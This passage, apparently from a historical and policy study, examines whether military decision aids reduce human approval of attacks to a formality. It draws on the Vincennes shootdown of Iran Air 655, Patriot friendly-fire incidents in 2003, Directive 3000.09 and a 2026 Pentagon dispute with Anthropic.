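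The students could also check a gauge that was never wrong, which a captain seldom has. His radar may be faulty, another ship may have misidentified the aircraft, and the enemy may be trying to deceive him. When he can't tell which source is right, following the computer may be his best option. The laboratory results apply more directly to a captain who has good evidence on another screen but doesn't look at it.

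Unlike a student, a lieutenant who ignores the computer might have to explain this to a superior, and he might also have orders to follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require military personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Even a lieutenant with no automation bias would then approve the wrong target when the algorithm was wrong, and the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote the procedures.

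## Approval in name and control in fact

The fifth premise of the charge is that human approval of an attack becomes a formality. A lieutenant with orders to trust the computer may still have to press a button before the missile launches, so on paper a person has approved the attack. Official inquiries into Aegis and Patriot, two air defense systems that American forces fielded in the 1980s, provide evidence for checking this premise.

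A person has effective control of an attack only if he has enough time to decide, information that could show that the target is the wrong one, the skill to use that information, and the authority to refuse. His approval is nominal if the attack requires his consent but he gives it without these things. One way to check whether approval was nominal is to ask if the same attacks would have gone ahead without him.

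### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

In the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq were attacking shipping in the Persian Gulf, and American warships were there to escort tankers. Iraq had hit an American warship, the *Stark*, by mistake the year before. American commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they didn't have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The Navy sent the cruiser *Vincennes* because its Aegis system was the best available defense against Iran's shore-based missiles.

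On the morning of 3 July, the ship's helicopter reported fire from Iranian gunboats. By 06:43 Greenwich time the *Vincennes* was fighting them with its guns. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs what happened next from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

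- **06:47.** Iran Air Flight 655 takes off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also uses. The ship's radar detects it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require for aircraft coming from Iran.
- **06:49.** The ship starts to warn the aircraft by radio, first on a military frequency and then on a civilian emergency frequency. Nobody answers.
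- **06:50.** The identification supervisor reports a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters use. Another operator tags the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen. One of the ship's two main guns jams.
- **06:51.** The aircraft is 28 miles away. The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns. Headquarters agrees but wants a warning first. An officer jumps up and says it may be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raises a hand to show that he has heard.
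- **06:52.** The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds his fire.
- **06:53.** At about 15 miles, Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending.
- **06:54:05.** Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later, and the first hits the airliner at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship.

All 290 people on board died.

### What Aegis displayed and what the crew reported

The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Its transponder was sending only an ordinary code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too. But after the attack, the ship reported an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. When Rogers turned the key, the airliner was above 12,000 feet, climbing, and flying at about 380 knots.

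Four large screens showed Rogers and his officers the position, course and speed of everything the ship was tracking, but couldn't show altitude. To find an aircraft's altitude, an officer had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small display at his console. Rogers seldom did this, because he thought his operators were better trained for it, and he relied on what they told him over the ship's internal voice circuits.

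The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was shouting by the end. Investigators never fully explained his mistake. He may have read out only the distance, in which case people who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have mistaken miles for thousands of feet. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was already convinced the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and unconsciously made the evidence fit. At least one of the men who remembered the figure of 7,800 feet may have been recalling the airliner's altitude after it was hit, since it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

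The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. To read a transponder, the identification supervisor had to place an electronic marker at the aircraft's range and move it himself as the aircraft moved. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airfield, so he may have picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground.

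A sailor could still have found the flight in the airline timetable. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, one sailor checked it and reported finding no such flight, partly because the room was dark, the airliner was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

### Did Rogers have effective control?

Rogers had the authority to refuse. At 20 miles he had permission to fire but waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. His approval was more than a formality, since without him the ship would probably have fired about two minutes earlier.

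Rogers had much less time than he needed. Fogarty estimated that about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting gunboats, and a hard turn at 30 knots had just thrown books and equipment onto the floor.

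But the most useful check would have been quick. The airliner was climbing fast enough that two altitude readings taken ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. Crist pointed out that Rogers's adviser on air threats could have seen the change on the console in front of him. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

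Rogers had created part of this problem by moving his best air defense officer to his side as an adviser, which left a less experienced man in that officer's usual job. Crist thought the change removed a second check on what the operators were saying. The replacement also pressed the wrong buttons several times during the firing procedure, while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon.

Rogers had authority, but he also had very little time, a crew of uneven skill and the wrong information. He did not have effective control, although the number that might have changed his mind was available on the ship.

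The headquarters that agreed to the attack came closer to approving it in name only. The task force commander could have refused, but he had no usable live data link to the ship and no time to verify the ship's report. His only condition was that the *Vincennes* give a warning first, and it had already started giving warnings. He relied on another officer's description, as senior commanders often have, and neither Aegis nor any other computer had advised him to agree.

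### Two readings of the same disaster

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty found no negligence. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The inquiry led to the censure of one officer. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, says he was at fault for not properly verifying what he told the captain. A US Department of Defense memorandum shows that the censure was later withdrawn on the defense secretary's orders.

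Critics found this much too lenient. Newsweek titled its 1992 account "Sea of Lies" (listed as a source in US Deadly Events' *USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655*). According to Fogarty's own findings, the ship's warnings told the aircraft that it was approaching a warship in international waters, but the *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the gunfight. Crowe blamed geography for the shortage of time. Even a long-range radar does give little warning next to an airfield, but commanders had chosen to fight there.

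Crowe and Crist also disagreed about the false altitude reports. Crist thought the last of them might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner.

The tapes don't support claims that the machine was to blame, such as a Stanford University web page's description of the shootdown as "one example of the failure of an autonomous weapon". Rogers had to turn a key, a second man had to choose the missile, and a third had to press "firing authorize". The third man had asked the system more than twenty times to assign a radar to guide the missiles, but the requests failed because a colleague hadn't finished the authorization. One automatic rule in use that morning labeled aircraft as assumed enemies,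 but only if they were above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. A person following a standing order gave the airliner that label.

The official reading, that the data were sound and people misread them, appears to favor the defenders of decision aids. Work, who blames overloaded commanders, suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented the deaths. Kahn and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they count the case as algorithm aversion, because the adviser didn't look at the correct altitude and so didn't reject it.

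Yet the investigators' recommendations make it hard to blame human error alone. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder marker follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a display that separated crucial information from the rest. Once an operator had typed "F-14" on the large screen, a crew member's guess appeared beside the radar measurements and could easily be mistaken for one.

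Even with accurate data, an automatic system set to fire at any assumed enemy that came close without answering would still have shot down this airliner.

The official reading supports the charge more than the other reading does. If Aegis had fired by itself, the case would be about delegating the decision in advance, and no one's approval would have been at issue. On the official account, the captain had final authority and an excellent source of data but still lacked what he needed to refuse. This supports only part of the charge, because Rogers deferred to his crew and no machine had recommended the attack.

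### How Patriot crews came to trust the software

Patriot is a much better test of whether people approve a machine's decisions in name only. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a missile defense system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where a target might well be a friendly aircraft.

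Early studies, including Hawley's, found that Patriot's software handled ambiguous situations badly, so when the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left people too little time to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley reports anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no accident.

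The Army came home very pleased with Patriot. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about research findings on people and automation, but he couldn't persuade the developers to be more careful. The Army then cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley thought the Army had come to trust the system naively.

### One minute for a Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had about a minute to decide.

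The software had classified the Tornado by its flight path and its failure to reply. The software's criteria were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

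The crew had no good way to find any of this out. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. They had learned to recognize general types of threat, but not false alarms. The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system".

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might have died while they waited. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

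That conclusion is fair to the crew, but it is a serious criticism of the arrangement. They had a minute to decide, hardly any independent information and no practice in spotting the machine's mistakes. The rules permitted them to fire but didn't require it, and their training had taught them not to refuse. Without a crew, a launcher that fired at whatever met the software's criteria would still have shot down the Tornado.

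This also makes the system's mode less important than it sounds, because a crew that never disagrees with the computer will shoot down the same aircraft whether it has to approve each launch or can only veto it. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley writes as if the battery was in automatic mode.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was a sensible way to put a person back in the loop.

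In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire. A launcher fired, and the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

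The officer had the authority to stop the attack but didn't know he had started it. The one piece of information he lacked was about his own weapon rather than the target. He had consented without meaning to, which is worse than consenting in name only.

A crew can still destroy a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and he doubted they knew they had hit an aircraft.

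### Four thousand friends for every enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Robert Everett, who had advised the Pentagon on Strategic Computing twenty years earlier, was on its task force. The board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, hitting at least eight, and none of the nine did any damage.

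But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war.

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a tiny error rate matters. The board thought Patriot units might have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had three million, and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would have given three false warnings along with nine real ones, so a quarter of its warnings would have been false. At one mistake in 100,000, it would have given thirty false warnings, and a crew that believed every warning would have been wrong more than three times out of four.

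The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also blamed poor links between air defense units and the identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years. More control would not have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado much if they still couldn't see what other units saw.

Hawley is less hopeful about the operators. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined it. He says it could mean little more in practice than "having a warm body" at the controls, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. An Army general described the operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for it.

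The Army changed its training after 2003, and crews now learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that operators still make the same kind of mistakes when tests depart from the script.

Hawley doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode, which crews may still need against a mass of ballistic missiles. The Air Force's response to the second shootdown shows the risk of slower approval. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. The controllers had a wider view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile would often arrive before they could answer. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

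### Neither weapon came from Strategic Computing

DARPA's program produced neither Aegis nor Patriot. The Army had the idea for Patriot in 1961, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, and the first Aegis cruiser entered service before DARPA published its plan. The three shootdowns therefore can't show that Strategic Computing removed anyone's control over a weapon. They are evidence of how crews use computers in combat, so they help in judging DARPA's assurance that people would still make the decisions.

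The three failures are also a biased sample, because inquiries follow disasters. They show that approval sometimes becomes nominal, but not how often. Other incidents ended safely, as when Stanislav Petrov rejected his computer's warning in 1983. On 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* fired, another American warship, the *Halsey*, warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening.

Of the systems DARPA planned, the pilot's associate is the closest parallel to Patriot. A pilot in combat might have less than the minute a Patriot crew had to decide, and he would depend on the associate to tell him which aircraft were hostile. If the Air Force also trained him to trust it, his spoken order to fire could become as much a formality as the Patriot crew's approval. He could at least check the target by eye when it was close enough to see.

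The comparison is much weaker for the naval planning system, because an admiral would have hours to decide. His difficulty would be closer to Rogers's, since he would need to know which information on his screen came from a sensor and which was someone's guess. A program with 20,000 rules would add more guesses.

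## Whether decision aids led on to automated weapons

The sixth premise of the charge is that building decision aids leads to building automated weapons. Even if an admiral kept full control of his planning system, building it might help to produce a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval. This is a claim about causes, so showing that the aids came before the weapons doesn't prove it, because cheaper microchips could have led to both.

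A decision aid could push an armed force towards automated weapons in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

### How an aid could lead to a weapon

Engineers might reuse a decision aid's technology in a weapon. A program that finds tanks in radar images for an intelligence officer could, with some changes, find them for a missile. If that happened, there should be contracts linking the two projects, shared software, or engineers who moved from one to the other.

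An armed force might also get so used to an aid that removing the human reviewer seems a small step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters receives 1,000 recommended targets a day and an officer needs two minutes to review each, which adds up to more than 33 hours of work. If the officers approve 995 of the targets, somebody will ask whether preventing five attacks justifies that work, even though one of the five targets may have been a school. A 99.5 percent approval rate could mean that the machine is accurate or that the officers have stopped checking. The clearest evidence that an armed force had become this used to an aid would be an order that abolished the review because of the aid's good record.

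Planners might come to expect automation and pay for it, even if the early machines didn't work. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that visions of such weapons prompt investment, competition and policy. They also think weapons completely beyond human control are still largely a conceptual possibility. Changed expectations would show up in budgets, job descriptions and new headquarters.

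Finally, a country might automate because it thinks an enemy is doing so. The belief doesn't have to be true. Cooper won money from Congress by citing a Japanese threat he didn't much believe in. Evidence of this motive would be documents that give a rival's automation as the reason for taking a person out of a decision.

### What became of DARPA's three applications

None of DARPA's three applications gained the authority to attack anything. The land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate remained experiments, and the naval programs only advised officers.

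In each case, the engineers gave the machine a smaller role in killing than DARPA's plan had allowed. The plan listed weapons delivery among the missions for vehicles and set no limit on what a pilot could arrange beforehand.

The program's end also provides little evidence that it changed what planners expected. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes how budget cuts and slow progress weakened it. Its managers wrote but never released a plan for a second phase, which made machine intelligence part of "software" instead of a separate goal. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988, and the original goals for artificial intelligence had disappeared by 1990. If the program had convinced the services that they needed machines to make lethal decisions, somebody would probably have fought harder for its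 funding.

They might have asked for it under another name, though. DARPA's separate "smart weapons" project of 1986 is the best evidence from within the agency that decision aids pushed toward automated lethal decisions, but it isn't strong. DARPA had already mentioned "predatory" homing weapons in its 1983 plan, and the Air Force was then working on lock-on-after-launch missiles, so interest in such weapons predated all of DARPA's new aids.

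Salisbury reports that the work on speech recognition and natural language moved into both military and commercial applications. A speech recognizer can pass on a pilot's order to fire, but it doesn't choose the target. The technology needed for a machine that hunts targets was much harder to reuse. Amarel found that systems built for one environment were difficult to apply in another. For example, a vision system developed for navigation couldn't be turned into a successful one for manufacturing. Adapting it to recognize enemy tanks would presumably have been difficult too.

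The records are incomplete, which matters more for some of these routes than for others. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later withdrew its funding, and the two historians never got the full access to files they had been promised. They saw one sample of the agency's e-mail, and people usually laughed when they asked for more. DARPA's staff couldn't see why anyone would want the material, and the program's veterans preferred to talk about technology rather than people and politics. The historians didn't suspect a cover-up. A contract to put an expert system into a missile would probably have turned up anyway, in private papers if not in the agency's files, but an officer's growing willingness to let a computer decide might have left no trace except in e-mail.

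### Automatic weapons by another path

The weapons of the period that could fire by themselves did not come from the decision aids. In Boyd, Conn and Trabucco's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (2025), Bradley Boyd, a former Army and Marine officer, traces Phalanx and Patriot to the arrival of microprocessors in weapons and notes that neither contains artificial intelligence in the modern sense. Phalanx also predates DARPA's plan, and Patriot's automatic mode came from an earlier missile defense system.

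This history supports the defenders less than it seems to. SAGE was itself a decision aid, and its later versions removed a person from one of the steps. A decision aid therefore led to more automation, though this happened a generation before Strategic Computing.

Patriot also shows how reliance can grow, since the Army went from forbidding its automatic mode to trusting it too much. The weapon had that mode from the start, and soldiers came to use it differently out of habit. They had a good reason to begin in 1991, because Iraq's missiles were so fast. The change wasn't permanent, since commanders tried to restore human control over firing after the first shootdown of 2003.

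Radio jamming gives armed forces a reason to automate whether or not they use decision aids. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate autonomous weapons, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a vehicle that needs instructions becomes useless when an enemy cuts its link. In 1984, Everett made much the same point about steering.

As far as the records show, Strategic Computing therefore contributed little to the automatic weapons that followed it. Decision aids in general could still push toward automated lethal decisions, and the aids now in use are a better test of that.

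### When several aids make a weapon

Reusing a decision aid's technology in a weapon is much easier today than it was for Amarel. The basic method of automatic target recognition, a model trained to recognize objects in images or other data, can show an analyst a truck or guide a drone into it. Boyd, who once directed the development of fighting systems at the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center, calls automatic target recognition "the wellspring from which almost every AI-enabled system flows". Armed drones such as the Switchblade use such a model, and so does Gospel, a program that helps the Israeli military find targets.

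The Pentagon's best-known aid began in 2017 as Project Maven, which helped analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. In the successor, the Maven Smart System, ARI describes a familiar division of labor: the software finds possible targets, and people decide what to do about them. Drawing on press reports, ARI says that American forces used the system in the 2026 war with Iran, with Anthropic's model Claude built into it, and that automated targeting let them strike faster than people alone could have. It also reports targeting errors and says it is unclear whether the analysts could properly assess the recommendations.

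Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, likewise says that the Pentagon used many such aids to plan strikes on Iran. Neither account shows how often officers rejected a target or how long they had to examine it. Without those figures, it is unclear whether "humans decide" means that officers had effective control or gave only nominal approval.

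Boyd gives an example of how several aids could together automate a lethal decision:

1. Software on a remotely piloted drone recognizes a possible target and reports it to a command center.
2. A program at the center compares thousands of targets with the available weapons and picks a weapon for each.
3. The program sends a firing order to a missile battery.
4. Another program tells the battery's crew where to move and when to fire.

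People fly the drone and launch the missile, but unless somebody at the command center approves the target, no person has chosen it. The decision is then automated under the definition used for Patriot and the land mine. The crew could refuse to fire, but they might know nothing about the target except that the order to attack it came from a computer.

CPSR's members had worried about a robot tank, but Boyd's example doesn't require one. Each program could have begun as an aid, and the lethal decision becomes automatic when someone connects the programs and leaves out an approval. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating this whole chain of software as a weapon system. CSIS wants the armed forces to adopt such software with suitable doctrine, training and regulation.

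Boyd also describes a possible next step. People in a system like this can be a "chokepoint" that keeps it from moving fast enough to win. One way to remove them is to give an artificial intelligence agent a general goal, such as gaining control of the air, and let it set and carry out the tasks. DARPA made the same argument from speed in 1983 but used it to justify advising the commander, while here it is a reason to do without people at some steps.

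### Do today's planners expect automation?

The Pentagon's recent plans are the kind of evidence that a change in expectations would produce. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. The services were to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December, the president was to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and the command was to begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, if Congress didn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary could delegate the authorities he already had.

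Established careers and headquarters are hard to change. ARI argues that weapons programs gain supporters, forces come to depend on the systems they have, and doctrine then adapts to the equipment. If so, requirements for human control are easier to impose before the equipment arrives.

But a person can still choose an unmanned weapon's targets, as when a pilot controls a drone by radio. The new command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Hegseth was also referring to cost and numbers when he compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated armored French knights at Agincourt in 1415. Neither his comparison nor the timetable suggests that experience with decision aids had persuaded anyone to remove the person who approves an attack.

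Evidence of competitive pressure is easier to find. According to ARI, two consecutive administrations have treated military artificial intelligence as a race in which moving slowly is worse than moving before the safety problems are solved. Boyd expects no military to forgo these systems, because they promise so much. Competition gives a country a reason to automate even if its own officers are happy with machines that only advise them.

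### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text says autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its annotated version of the directive, the research institute CNAS (2023) noted that this wording hadn't changed since 2012 and that a change would have been very significant.

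The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then operate by itself, without manual control or a human in the loop. This lets people delegate in advance, so an officer who switches on a weapon's automatic mode may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the phrase.

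DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Jacky drew a similar line in 1987, when he asked who selects the target.

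But an operator can "select" targets by studying one building for a day or by accepting forty of a computer's suggestions in ten minutes. A missile that then flies to the chosen coordinates would presumably be semi-autonomous in both cases, so the definition doesn't show whether the operator's approval was only nominal.

The directive addresses some of what the *Vincennes* and Patriot crews lacked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the Pentagon must test whether a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the directive's exclusions are wide, covering mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. DARPA's land vehicle would have been exempt, and a program that only recommends targets may be too. CSIS wants to close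 that gap by changing the definition.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the resulting argument in Washington over whether the rules were adequate for AI-assisted bombing. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgment. He was right to ask about testing, because a new directive could keep the phrase "human judgment" and still weaken that judgment by cutting the tests that show whether operators understand the weapon.

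Congress was considering its own rules. A Senate committee approved fairly detailed ones, while a House committee mostly told the Pentagon to consider the same issues when it updated the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes Congress's interest to unease about the administration's changes and describes the Senate version's chances of becoming law as uncertain.

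ARI's more concrete proposal would give a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. A minimum is better than nothing, and it would make weapons that never wait for a person the exception. But the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen had about a minute. They lacked information and training, which another five seconds would not have given them. ARI also proposed making companies document a system's known failures before the Pentagon buys it, which might have helped the crew more.

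### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over whether a decision aid may become a weapon led to a lawsuit in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a later court opinion as saying that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass spying on Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before.

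The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful and, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), called the government's conduct retaliation.

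On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found enough grounds for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported in October. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

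The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude could include autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits them under certain conditions. Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than that policy imposed. The demand doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to let Claude choose targets, since a customer may want the right to every lawful use without intending most of them. There is also a reasonable argument that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how its forces fight.

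The dispute also shows how much closer aids and weapons have become. In the 1980s, an engineer who wanted to turn FRESH into a weapon would have had to start again, because the program contained information about broken destroyers but nothing about how to recognize an enemy. Claude was already part of a targeting aid when the two sides argued over whether the Pentagon could also use it in autonomous weapons. The immediate obstacle to that use was a contract clause, although engineers would still have had a lot of work to do.

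### Control by whom?

Suchman, who helped write the critics' assessment in 1985, returns to the subject in "Il/legal War", her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection. The chapter is about "meaningful human control", the phrase many governments and campaigners use for the control people must keep when an attack involves machines. Most debate about it concerns operators and commanders, but Suchman extends it, as her subtitle indicates, to how a democracy governs its wars.

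This goes well beyond what Suchman, Ornstein and Smith argued in 1985. They said they did not object to military projects as such, and they concentrated on whether anyone could make automated decisions reliable. According to the collection's note on Suchman, she is now concerned with whose bodies military systems incorporate, the consequences for social justice and "the possibility for a less violent world". Making computers more reliable would resolve much of the 1985 objection but do little to address these concerns.

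There is some continuity, though. The 1985 warning about a false sense of security also applied to the public. Voters who believe that computers make war precise may ask fewer questions about whether to fight, even if an officer carefully approves every target.

Boyd argues that the machines can help soldiers. Armed forces now collect more information than their people can examine, so some of it goes unread unless a machine sorts it. He thinks that aids which combine target recognition with analysis can make human decisions faster and possibly better. They may also suggest a plan that no officer would have thought of, much as a computer surprised a champion of the board game Go in 2016 with a move that no one expected a human to play. Automating one task can also leave a person freer to judge another. Few people can fly a drone through a forest and watch a target at the same time, but software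 that avoids the trees lets the operator concentrate on the target.

Cooper promised that decision aids would free commanders for larger questions, and a drone that avoids trees on its own is a better example of this than any he gave. Avoiding trees is a separate task from deciding whom to kill, so the operator gives up nothing that matters to the lethal decision. When software recognizes the target, the operator does give up part of what matters to that decision.

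Boyd also acknowledges that a model's output is only probably right, and that it becomes less reliable as a battle departs from the data used to train the model. If people therefore have to supervise the model closely, it may be more trouble than it is worth. He says this is why people were still piloting the drones in Ukraine in late 2025. On this account, the unreliability of decision aids holds back the move to automated weapons, so a reliable aid removes an obstacle to it.

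Lena Trabucco, a contributor to the same collection as Boyd, adds that human control includes the lawyers who judge whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war. Boyd asks whether people must exercise control continuously, only during a strike, or while engineers are building the system, and how much they can control a weapon before it stops being useful. He has no clear answer, and he expects armed forces to choose according to how much danger they are in. A country losing a war might then give up human approval just when its officers were most tired and frightened, and most needed someone to check their decisions.
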